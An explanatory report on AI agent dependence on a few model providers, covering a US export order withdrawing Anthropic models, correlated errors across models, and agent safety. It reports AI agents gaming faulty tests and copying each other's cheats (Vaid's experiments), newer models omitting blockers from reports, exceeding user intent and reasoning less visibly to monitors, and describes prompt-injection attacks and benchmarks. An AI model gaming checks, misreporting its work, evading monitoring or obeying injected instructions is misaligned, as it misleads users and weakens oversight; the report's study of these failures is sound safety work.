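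Outside experts had to guess which power the department was using. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed to the department's authority over activities that might involve weapons of mass destruction. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House understood that the department had used a rule about military intelligence. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, asked for the factual basis, how long Anthropic had been given to fix the problem, and whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard.

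Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, said at a hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risk, S&P Global reports. He also said that this kind of letter did not need the review by other departments that a licence application gets. Skipping that review saves time in an emergency, but it means fewer people can stop a mistake.

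### What customers lost

The best-documented customer is Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for drafting legal documents and managing cases. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued the federal government in Washington, DC, to have the order canceled, and said it would seek a suspension in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company describing the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

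Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export and emergency law and broke the rules for administrative decisions. It also said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and running its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The contract did not help, because Anthropic could not lawfully supply the model to Legion's Canadian developers without a licence.

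Legion's claim of "existential" harm is hard to accept at face value. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Legion's developers could still use Anthropic's older models. A company seeking an urgent injunction also has to argue that it is suffering irreparable harm. Legion's complaint that it would develop its product more slowly and fall behind was more plausible. But every competitor had lost Fable 5 too, so Legion could lose ground mainly to companies that were getting more out of other providers' models.

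Legion has since dropped the suit. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, says the dismissal followed the return of international access. Legion's case therefore ended without a ruling on whether the order was legal, and the government can make the same argument again.

Other users lost work in progress. The Next Web reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access. Ynetnews' *US move to restrict Anthropic models turns AI race into geopolitical test* quotes a researcher who had used the model for a day and a half and found that it sped up her research considerably. She objected to losing it without warning or any date for its return.

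Most agents built on Claude probably kept working, because the order covered only two models in the family. A builder that had moved to Fable 5 on June 9 could move back to Opus 4.8, and probably still had its prompts and tests from a few days before. The same order would have done much more damage a year later. By then many builders would have adapted their agents to Fable 5, and Anthropic might have retired some of the older models. Even in June, if one employee had started the 150 hours of hand-graded testing described earlier on June 15, they would still have been testing when Fable 5 came back.

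Getting the same model from another host, as Windsurf had done in 2025, didn't help because Fable 5 was also unavailable through the cloud companies, whose customers were the last to get it back. An older Claude model was an adequate backup during this order, but it would be useless if an order covered the whole Claude family.

### The Pentagon's designation

The Pentagon had already acted against Anthropic's whole family of models in February, when it designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to allow unrestricted military use of Claude and had raised concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026).

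Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) explains that the designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's products for Pentagon work. They can still use Claude for other customers. A contractor that sells the same agent to the Pentagon and to hospitals might keep Claude for the hospitals, but it has to build and test a Pentagon version on another provider's model, because older versions of Claude are barred too.

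Anthropic sued in March and has since won in one court and lost in another. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising the government's views on AI. She found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model", Huamani reports. On September 25, a divided appeals court panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

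The two rulings can coexist because they concern separate designations under different laws, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The ruling against Anthropic still stood in mid-November.

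The majority in Washington accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, the law firm reports. Every provider of a hosted model has that ability, so the argument would apply equally to OpenAI or Google, but the government used it against a company it was already quarrelling with. A builder whose agent depends on a hosted model has the same worry on a smaller scale, though it rarely has reason to suspect sabotage.

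### Three providers, one government

GPT, Claude and Gemini come from competing companies, but all three are American. A German builder that uses all of them is well protected if one company raises its prices or has an outage. It is much less protected if the US government bars foreigners from using the newest models, because it would lose access to those models from all three companies at once. Users of most products in the AI Agent Index are therefore exposed to American policy, even if they never deal with an American company directly.

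Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, written for lawyers, warns that global firms might eventually have to decide which tools staff can use based on their citizenship. Agents complicate this further, because if an American starts a task with one and a colleague in London takes it over, the company may have to work out whether the handover is an export.

Critics in Europe objected to the unpredictability as much as to the loss of access. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance. The interruption to the AI Security Institute's work supports the safety point, since the order stopped an allied government from testing the models that Washington considered dangerous. European customers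 also had less recourse than Legion, which could ask its own country's courts and legislators for help.

Switching to a provider in another country would replace one government's control with another's. A Chinese provider has to obey the Chinese government, and a French one would have to obey France and the EU. Sovereign models and downloaded open-weight models reduce this exposure in different ways, but they are more expensive or perform less well.

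### Exception or pattern?

The June order was probably exceptional. It was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI model off the market. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Both sides wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry.

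The government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reports. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, by the research group Center for AI Safety, predicts that such interventions will become more frequent as models grow more powerful. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Axios that customers of OpenAI and Google now face the same risk of a cut-off as Anthropic's.

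The official policy is still voluntary. Under an executive order from June 2, developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on trusted partners for early access. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. After seeing Anthropic lose its best model for 18 days, other developers may feel they have little choice.

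After the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government more access to its models before release and computing power for testing them. It is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into real attacks, and how easy they are to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. A shared scale could make future decisions more predictable, but the companies writing it have an interest in keeping their models on sale, and the government has not promised to follow it.

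Withdrawing a model disrupts agent builders much more than delaying one. If the government limits GPT-5.6 before its general release, few agents depend on it yet and existing ones keep running. The June order withdrew Fable 5 when it was already in use, though only for three days. The US government has withdrawn a released model in this way only once so far, but its influence over who gets new models first looks increasingly routine. A builder that waits a few weeks before adopting a new model avoids much of the risk seen in June, though waiting would not have helped a defence contractor using Claude.

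## Do agents built on the same or similar models make the same mistakes?

A second provider can keep an agent running through an outage or a government order. A builder may also want a second model to check the first one's work, but that only helps if the two tend to make different mistakes. In the earlier invoice example, an agent and its checker both misread 04/05 as 5 April, although they ran on rival companies' models. Researchers have tried to measure how often different models make the same mistake, but they disagree about how to interpret the results.

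### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose a company has three AI reviewers approve or reject each expense claim, and it follows the majority. Each reviewer is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong about the same claim is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent. If the three always give the same answer, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time and the company has paid for two reviewers it didn't need. If they act as one half the time and independently the other half, the majority is wrong 6.4 percent of the time. Adding reviewers hardly helps in that last case. Even with a thousand of them, the error rate would still be about 5 percent, because half the time they would all be repeating one reviewer's opinion.

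Correlated errors also make agreement less reassuring. If three reviewers each misjudge 10% of true-or-false claims, and their errors are independent, about 1 in 730 of their unanimous verdicts is wrong. That rises to about 1 in 17 if half the time they all copy one reviewer's verdict. Gradient Institute (2026), a research organisation, warns that agreement among agents looks like a sign of reliability to whoever oversees them, even though correlated failures can easily produce it.

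### How everyone can choose the better algorithm and lose

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers use the same model or models that behave alike. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster.

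They imagined two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm's ranking 60 percent. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire, calculated with the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed.

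| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm hires better people on average by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both use it and get 6.18 each, although they would have got 6.21 each if neither had.

Sharing a ranking hurts whichever firm hires second, because it has to take the algorithm's second choice. A separate ranking would give it another chance to spot a good candidate the algorithm underrated. A firm with a more accurate ranking is also more likely to take the best candidate. This leaves weaker candidates for its rival, which the firm has no reason to consider. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

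The loss in the table is only about half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4 percent, and others with no loss at all. In one standard ranking model, a firm does just as well with a shared algorithm as with an equally accurate one of its own. A big enough gain in accuracy also outweighs the harm from sharing, since a perfect algorithm would give each firm 7.5. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

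The theory applies to agents whose users compete for the same thing, such as staff or rental flats. Two companies that use agents to process invoices aren't competing for anything, so the only danger is that both agents misread the same invoice.

### Do different models give the same wrong answers?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used hundreds of models' published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so Kim and colleagues measured how often a pair of models picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

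| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM. On HELM, a Google model and a model from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

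Models from the same company agreed more on errors, but on HELM the difference was only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. The study's regression predicts about 74 percent agreement on errors for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. A builder who pairs two frontier models from rival companies is choosing models roughly like these.

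More accurate models also make fewer mistakes, which can outweigh their greater tendency to make the same ones. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions and share half of those errors. They then give the same wrong answer on 10 percent of questions. If their successors are each wrong on 5 percent and share 80 percent of those errors, the figure falls to 4 percent. Fewer errors would get past both models, even though the second would catch a smaller proportion of the first's mistakes.

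Kim and colleagues also had one model grade another's answers. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. This overrating was particularly large for models from its own company. The grader also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. A builder who uses one model to check another should therefore test the checker on cases where a person has established the right answer.

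### When every firm turns down the same person

To see how shared errors might affect hiring, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated up to 20 firms with the same vacancy, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. When 20 firms each used a different model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent (0.75^20) if the firms had chosen at random and 75 percent if they had all used the same model.

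The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem, because some applicants were a poor fit for the job and sensible recruiters would all have rejected them. Using different models was still much better than using only one.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in about 4 million real applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose software judged people by how they played online games. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, more than chance would predict. Applicants would have needed to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

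Pymetrics' software did not use language models, and it mostly used a separate model for each position. But all of those models came from one company and relied on largely the same games. Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The pattern of rejections was what one would expect if the companies had decided independently. But the fictitious applicants were probably more alike than real ones, so employers had less reason to agree about them.

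*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that people worry too much about this kind of exclusion. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Even if every firm ranks the applicants identically, whoever comes second gets the next job. The paper does accept a different objection to using one algorithm, that a varied set can pool more information than a single algorithm of similar quality. A single system that combined the varied algorithms could do as well or better, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether anyone could build one.

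A second simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this argument. When 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, 30 people got jobs regardless of which models the firms used. Those who were hired got jobs at firms they preferred when all the firms shared one model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. The firms hired the best people when they used the latest model from each AI developer, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models.

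Hedden and Raghavan's reply works well for jobs, where one person's rejection leaves a place for somebody else, but less well for decisions with no fixed number of places. If every bank's agent wrongly flags the same customer as a fraudster, that customer has no other bank to turn to, and no other customer benefits.

### Forecasts that miss together

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from the three main families, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers were already known. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro concluded that the three models were in effect "a single oracle with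 noise".

Some of the questions had been settled as early as 2019, so the models may have seen the answers in their training data. Spiro flagged 27.1 percent of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were right and more than 95 percent confident. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. But this filter misses answers that only one or two of the models had seen, and it removes questions that all three forecast well without having seen the answer. On the remaining questions, GPT-4o and Gemini did barely better than they would have by always answering 50 percent.

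The larger problem is that every model's error is measured against the same outcome, so errors can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If two people independently gave each question a random probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and half the answers turned out to be yes, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95, because both would be too low whenever the answer was yes and too high whenever it was no. Correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 are therefore much weaker evidence of shared bias than they look. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

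### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Models from rival companies could easily have the same blind spots, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically how shared data can cause shared failures. Suppose one in 1,000 qualified job applicants has an unusual background, and three models learn from the same sample of 1,000 of these applicants. There is about a 37 percent chance that nobody in the sample has that background, in which case all three models may reject such applicants. If each model had its own sample of 1,000, the chance that all three samples lacked anyone with that background would be about 5 percent.

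Training another model on the same data will not fill this kind of gap. It can help when an error comes from randomness in training, since the next model may get that case right. An earlier study, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), found that sharing training data made outcomes more alike, but the effect of sharing a foundation model was "more complicated".

Models might also fail together because some questions are hard. Suppose two models are each right on 95 percent of easy questions and 45 percent of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 70 percent. From those scores alone, we would expect independent models to both be right or both be wrong on 58 percent of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). The actual figure would be about 70 percent, even if question difficulty were the only link between their results.

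Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the measured agreement this could explain. Two of them had helped start the debate, since Nikhil Garg worked on the study of correlated errors with Kim and Manish Raghavan on the 2021 theory paper. They used item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In their version,

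probability of a correct response = Φ(*aθ* + *d*)

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the item is, *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method could also allow for wrong answers that are especially tempting. They then subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and checked whether what was left over still moved together across models.

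The first experiment compared results from the same two leaderboards with and without allowing for question difficulty. Allowing for it removed much of the apparent excess agreement between models, and some correlations went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this evidence, much of the agreement that looked like monoculture arose because the same questions are hard for different models.

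The second experiment casts doubt on that conclusion. Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty throughout but changed which models they compared. When they used only OpenAI's models from HELM, those models seemed almost uncorrelated, although they probably shared much of their design and training data. As the researchers added other companies' models, correlations among the OpenAI models appeared.

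They got the same result with 57 small models they had trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty of these used the same technique, random forests. The random forests looked independent when analysed alone, but comparing them with models that worked differently showed that they were making similar mistakes.

This happens because the method has to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If every model in the comparison has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. The blind spot can be detected only if the comparison includes a model that gets those questions right. Jo and colleagues conclude that monoculture is hardest to measure when it exists.

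Jo and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations for HELM, where a single scale of ability accounted for most of the differences between models. The Hugging Face data had more variety. Its models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than which subjects they were good at, and the researchers concluded that this showed some real monoculture. More data alone cannot settle the general question, because a flexible enough description of the questions and models can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers also have to decide which kinds of agreement count as normal.

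*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models and also reached a middle position. The models were similar, but changing the prompts produced some variety.

Much of this dispute doesn't affect the error rate for the company with three reviewers. If two reviewers fail on the same claim, the majority is wrong, whether the claim was hard or the reviewers shared a blind spot. But the cause does affect how the company should respond. A differently trained model might catch a blind spot, while a claim that is hard for every available model needs a person or better information.

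### From exam questions to agents

A multiple-choice test is a poor proxy for an agent's work. Each HELM question has only three wrong answers, so two models that both get it wrong will often pick the same one. An agent updating a customer record can go wrong in many more ways, which should make identical errors rarer. It can also run a search, notice an inconsistency and try again. But two agents can make different mistakes that both leave the record wrong. The models Kim and colleagues tested are also old now, and current ones would get many of those questions right.

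*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) provides more direct evidence about agents. It examines 19 coding agents that each tried to fix 500 real software bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The agents used 14 models or combinations of models and eight scaffolds, so the study could compare the effect of sharing a model with that of sharing a scaffold.

| What the two agents had in common | Share of bugs that both fixed or both failed to fix |
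|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, different scaffolds | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, different scaffolds | 85–88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, different scaffolds | 93% |
| The SWE-agent scaffold, different models | 47–85% |
| The OpenHands scaffold, different models | 66–88% |

These percentages count bugs that both agents fixed, so two good agents will score highly even if their failures are unrelated. The two agents using Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 79 and 78 percent of the bugs, so by chance alone they would have had the same outcome on about 67 percent. They actually had the same outcome on 93 percent, which means that when one failed, the other also failed more than 80 percent of the time. A company that used one to back up the other would have gained very little, even though different teams had built their scaffolds.

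The scaffold also mattered less with each new model. Switching scaffolds changed the success rate by 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. If this continues, agents from different builders that share a model will increasingly succeed and fail on the same tasks.

Using different models did not remove the overlap either. All 19 agents failed to fix the same 55 bugs, 11 percent of the total. If their failures had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no such bugs. Twelve of the 55 needed changes to ten lines or fewer, and human annotators had judged that each would take less than an hour to fix. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agents' attempts at these 12 and found that the agents had located the right file every time. In ten cases they misjudged where or how widely to make the fix, often treating a symptom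 instead of the cause.

One of these bugs was in matplotlib, a program for drawing charts. On some screens, it saved a chart at double its proper resolution, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the chart. The solution was a three-line change to how the program saved charts. The best agent instead edited four files to stop the program from doubling the resolution for the screen.

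Jo and colleagues' objection also applies to this apparent shared blind spot, since the bugs may have been hard for any system. Each agent attempted each bug only once, so some of the disagreement between agents may be due to chance. Coding is also unusual because tests give an unambiguous result. There is no comparable evidence on how often agents that answer customers or book travel fail together.

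### Mistakes that agents copy from each other

Agents can make the same mistakes without any contact, but those that work in teams can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

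Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or stop and report the fault. An agent could also cheat by writing code to produce the answer the faulty test expected, which the instructions forbade. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

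Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of submitted code, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

Some agents cheated without copying anyone. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, according to which the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone saw the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Those agents had nobody to copy, so this was a shared error of the kind described earlier, in which many agents with the same model and instructions responded in the same way.

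Agents can also copy bad ideas from each other that they probably would not have had themselves. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheat in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Within three more rounds, the share of agents cheating on the problem rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest.

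Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning, and two after a second.

A builder can stop agents from copying each other by hiding their work from one another, but the agents then lose the benefits of working as a team, and they can still make errors that come from a shared model. The cheating carried over to new problems mainly within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem 70 percent of the time if they continued in that conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent,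 not much above the 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record.

These results probably overstate how quickly cheating would spread in ordinary work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found the reverse pattern with older models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A team that mixed models might include some agents that refused to pass a cheat on, but Vaid did not test mixed teams.

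## Does building on a few models make agents safer or less safe?

Agents that behave alike can share strengths as well as weaknesses. If a provider trains its model to ignore hostile instructions hidden in web pages, every agent on that model gets some protection, even if its builder has never heard of the problem. If the next version is worse at this, all the agents that use it become more vulnerable. This matters more when an agent's safety depends more on its model than on its scaffold.

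### What the model supplies and what the builder adds

An agent gets its refusals and its honesty about what it has and hasn't done mostly from its model. It also inherits the model's resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) explains that software cannot reliably separate data from instructions inside a language model. The researchers regard this as an insecure feature more than a bug, because language models are useful largely because they follow instructions in ordinary language.

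The scaffold determines what happens when the model gets something wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, for a coding model from November 2025, describes two separate kinds of protection. OpenAI trained the model to handle harmful tasks and prompt injections. It also added a sandbox around the model, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, and settings that limit its internet access. Another company using such a model in its own scaffold would get the training but would have to build the sandbox itself and decide when the agent must stop and ask a person.

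Suppose a shop's agent reads 100 emails a month that contain a hidden instruction to send a refund, and the model follows 2 percent of those instructions. The agent then sends two fraudulent refunds a month. If the scaffold allows refunds of up to $5,000, the shop could lose $10,000 a month, but with a limit of $50 it could lose only $100. Switching to a model that follows half as many of these instructions would halve the potential loss, while lowering the limit would cut it by 99 percent.

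Permissions help much less with honesty. An agent that fails to open a file and leaves the failure out of its report has not exceeded any limit, so the scaffold has nothing to block.

### When a new version is less safe

A safety regression occurs when a new model version behaves less safely in some respect than the one it replaces. Regressions often arrive with improvements, as in OpenAI's recent releases. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks, including by taking actions the user had not asked for, though it did so rarely. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, but its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour, which made the model harder to monitor.

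In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a more efficient model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception".

| Version | What improved | What got worse |
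|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity | Went beyond the user's intent more often |
| GPT-6 Astra | Resisted prompt injection and jailbreaks better | Harder to monitor through its written reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Left out obstacles more often |

Leaving an obstacle out of the final report can mislead the user, because that report is often all they read. Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a year's invoices from 12 monthly files, and the August file is missing. A careful agent adds up the other 11 and says that August is missing. If the agent doesn't mention it, the user gets a total that looks complete but is wrong, and may not find out until the accounts fail to balance.

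OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced these omissions. Builders using other scaffolds don't get that correction automatically, so they have to add their own instructions to counter the model's tendency to leave out obstacles. This isn't difficult for a builder who knows about the problem, and some may be able to copy OpenAI's wording, since it publishes the code of Codex's scaffold. But instructions that work with Codex's tools may work less well with others, and a customer who made an agent from a template may never see the relevant instructions.

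A builder can check for this flaw with a fairly small test by planting obstacles in the agent's tasks. If the old version fails to report 5 percent of them and the new one 15 percent, running about 140 tasks on each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The builder can also have the scaffold show the user the error from a failed tool call, whatever the model writes, because the scaffold ran the call.

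OpenAI handled another regression in the same release differently. After finding that the two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, it adjusted what they would refuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes this as a partial fix. Because OpenAI changed the models themselves, the fix should also reach agents built by other developers.

### Can builders test every new version?

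OpenAI published safety results for three releases in 11 weeks: GPT-6 Astra on September 3, updated versions of two smaller models on October 7 (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026), and the GPT-6.2 models on November 17. A builder who spent 150 hours grading each release by hand, as in the earlier example, would need roughly one full-time employee for those 11 weeks just to measure whether the agent still did its job.

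Rare failures take far more testing to detect. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one task in 1,000, and a new version doubles the rate to two in 1,000. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, a builder would need to run about 23,500 tasks on each version and have a reliable way to grade them. Few small builders could manage that. They can test their most dangerous tools more heavily, but for most rare failures they have to trust the provider.

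Some builders adopt new models immediately. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the makers of the coding agent Devin on putting the model into their scaffold on launch day. They had evidently tested it beforehand, since they reported excellent results on an internal benchmark and praised its computer use, writing and grasp of code. Without early access, a builder has to choose between this sort of testing and launching on the first day.

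Customers have even less control. When HubSpot moved its customers' existing agents to GPT-5 in January, it may well have tested the change, but it could not have tested every agent customers had made. Keeping the old model longer would have given those customers more time to test their agents, though it would also have delayed any safety improvements in the new one.

### Changing the model and keeping the scaffold

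Researchers can measure how much an agent's security depends on its model by running the same attacks on different models in the same scaffold. Bazinska and colleagues did this on a large scale. They describe an agent as a model *m* plus a set of functions *f*, roughly its scaffold, and vary *m* while keeping *f* fixed.

They did not run whole agents. Each call to a model can include everything it needs to produce the next step, so they froze agents at the moment of an attack and compared what different models did next. They call these frozen moments threat snapshots. They made ten, each from a different application, and gave each one three levels of defence:

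- a basic level, with minimal security instructions
- a stricter level, with more detailed instructions and, where relevant, more harmless material around the attack
- a level that adds a second copy of the same model as a judge to the basic version

Bazinska and colleagues collected realistic attacks by turning the snapshots into a public game. Players produced 194,331 unique attacks. The researchers built a benchmark from these and tested 34 models on it, repeating each attack several times because a model's answers vary. Models with stronger reasoning were more secure, but larger models were no more secure than smaller ones. So a builder cannot assume that the largest model is the safest, even if it does the agent's work best.

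The result helps in choosing a model, but it gives little idea of how often a finished agent would do harm. A real scaffold might block an action that a snapshot counts as a successful attack. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that the surrounding software is crucial in practice, for example because it restricts what an agent can do at each step. Their comparison also includes any filters that providers run around their models, so a low attack score may be partly due to the filters. Several of the researchers work for Lakera, an AI security company, while others are from the UK's AI Security Institute and ETH Zürich.

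*SecureGARD* (2026) tested the opposite situation, in which the scaffold has strong defences. The paper introduces a software layer that governs an agent's tool calls while it runs, and tests five models behind it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. Each model had the same tasks, rules and limit on tool interactions. No attack succeeded with any of them, but the share of legitimate tasks they completed when not under attack ranged from 23.4 to 61.4 percent.

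Such a low completion rate makes the weakest of these agents easier to secure, since an agent that does little has few chances to do harm. But the layer also stopped every attack on the best-performing model. Some risk remains even when no attack succeeds, because an agent that withstands 600 independent attacks could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.5 percent, and real attackers can adapt to a defence once they have encountered it.

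These two studies are compatible. Bazinska and colleagues removed most of the scaffold's protection, which exposed the differences between models, while *SecureGARD* added so much protection that those differences stopped mattering for security. The safety an agent inherits from its model probably matters most when the agent has broad permissions and few checks, which is also when a regression in the model would do the most damage.

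A coding agent can write insecure code even when nobody attacks the agent. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, Compagna (2026) describes how the security company Endor Labs compared two models by running Codex on the same real-world coding tasks, first with GPT-5.6 Sol and then with GPT-6 Astra.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the functional tests | 67.6% | 82.1% |
| Passed the security tests | 20.1% | 34.1% |
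| Difference between the two | 47.5 points | 48.0 points |

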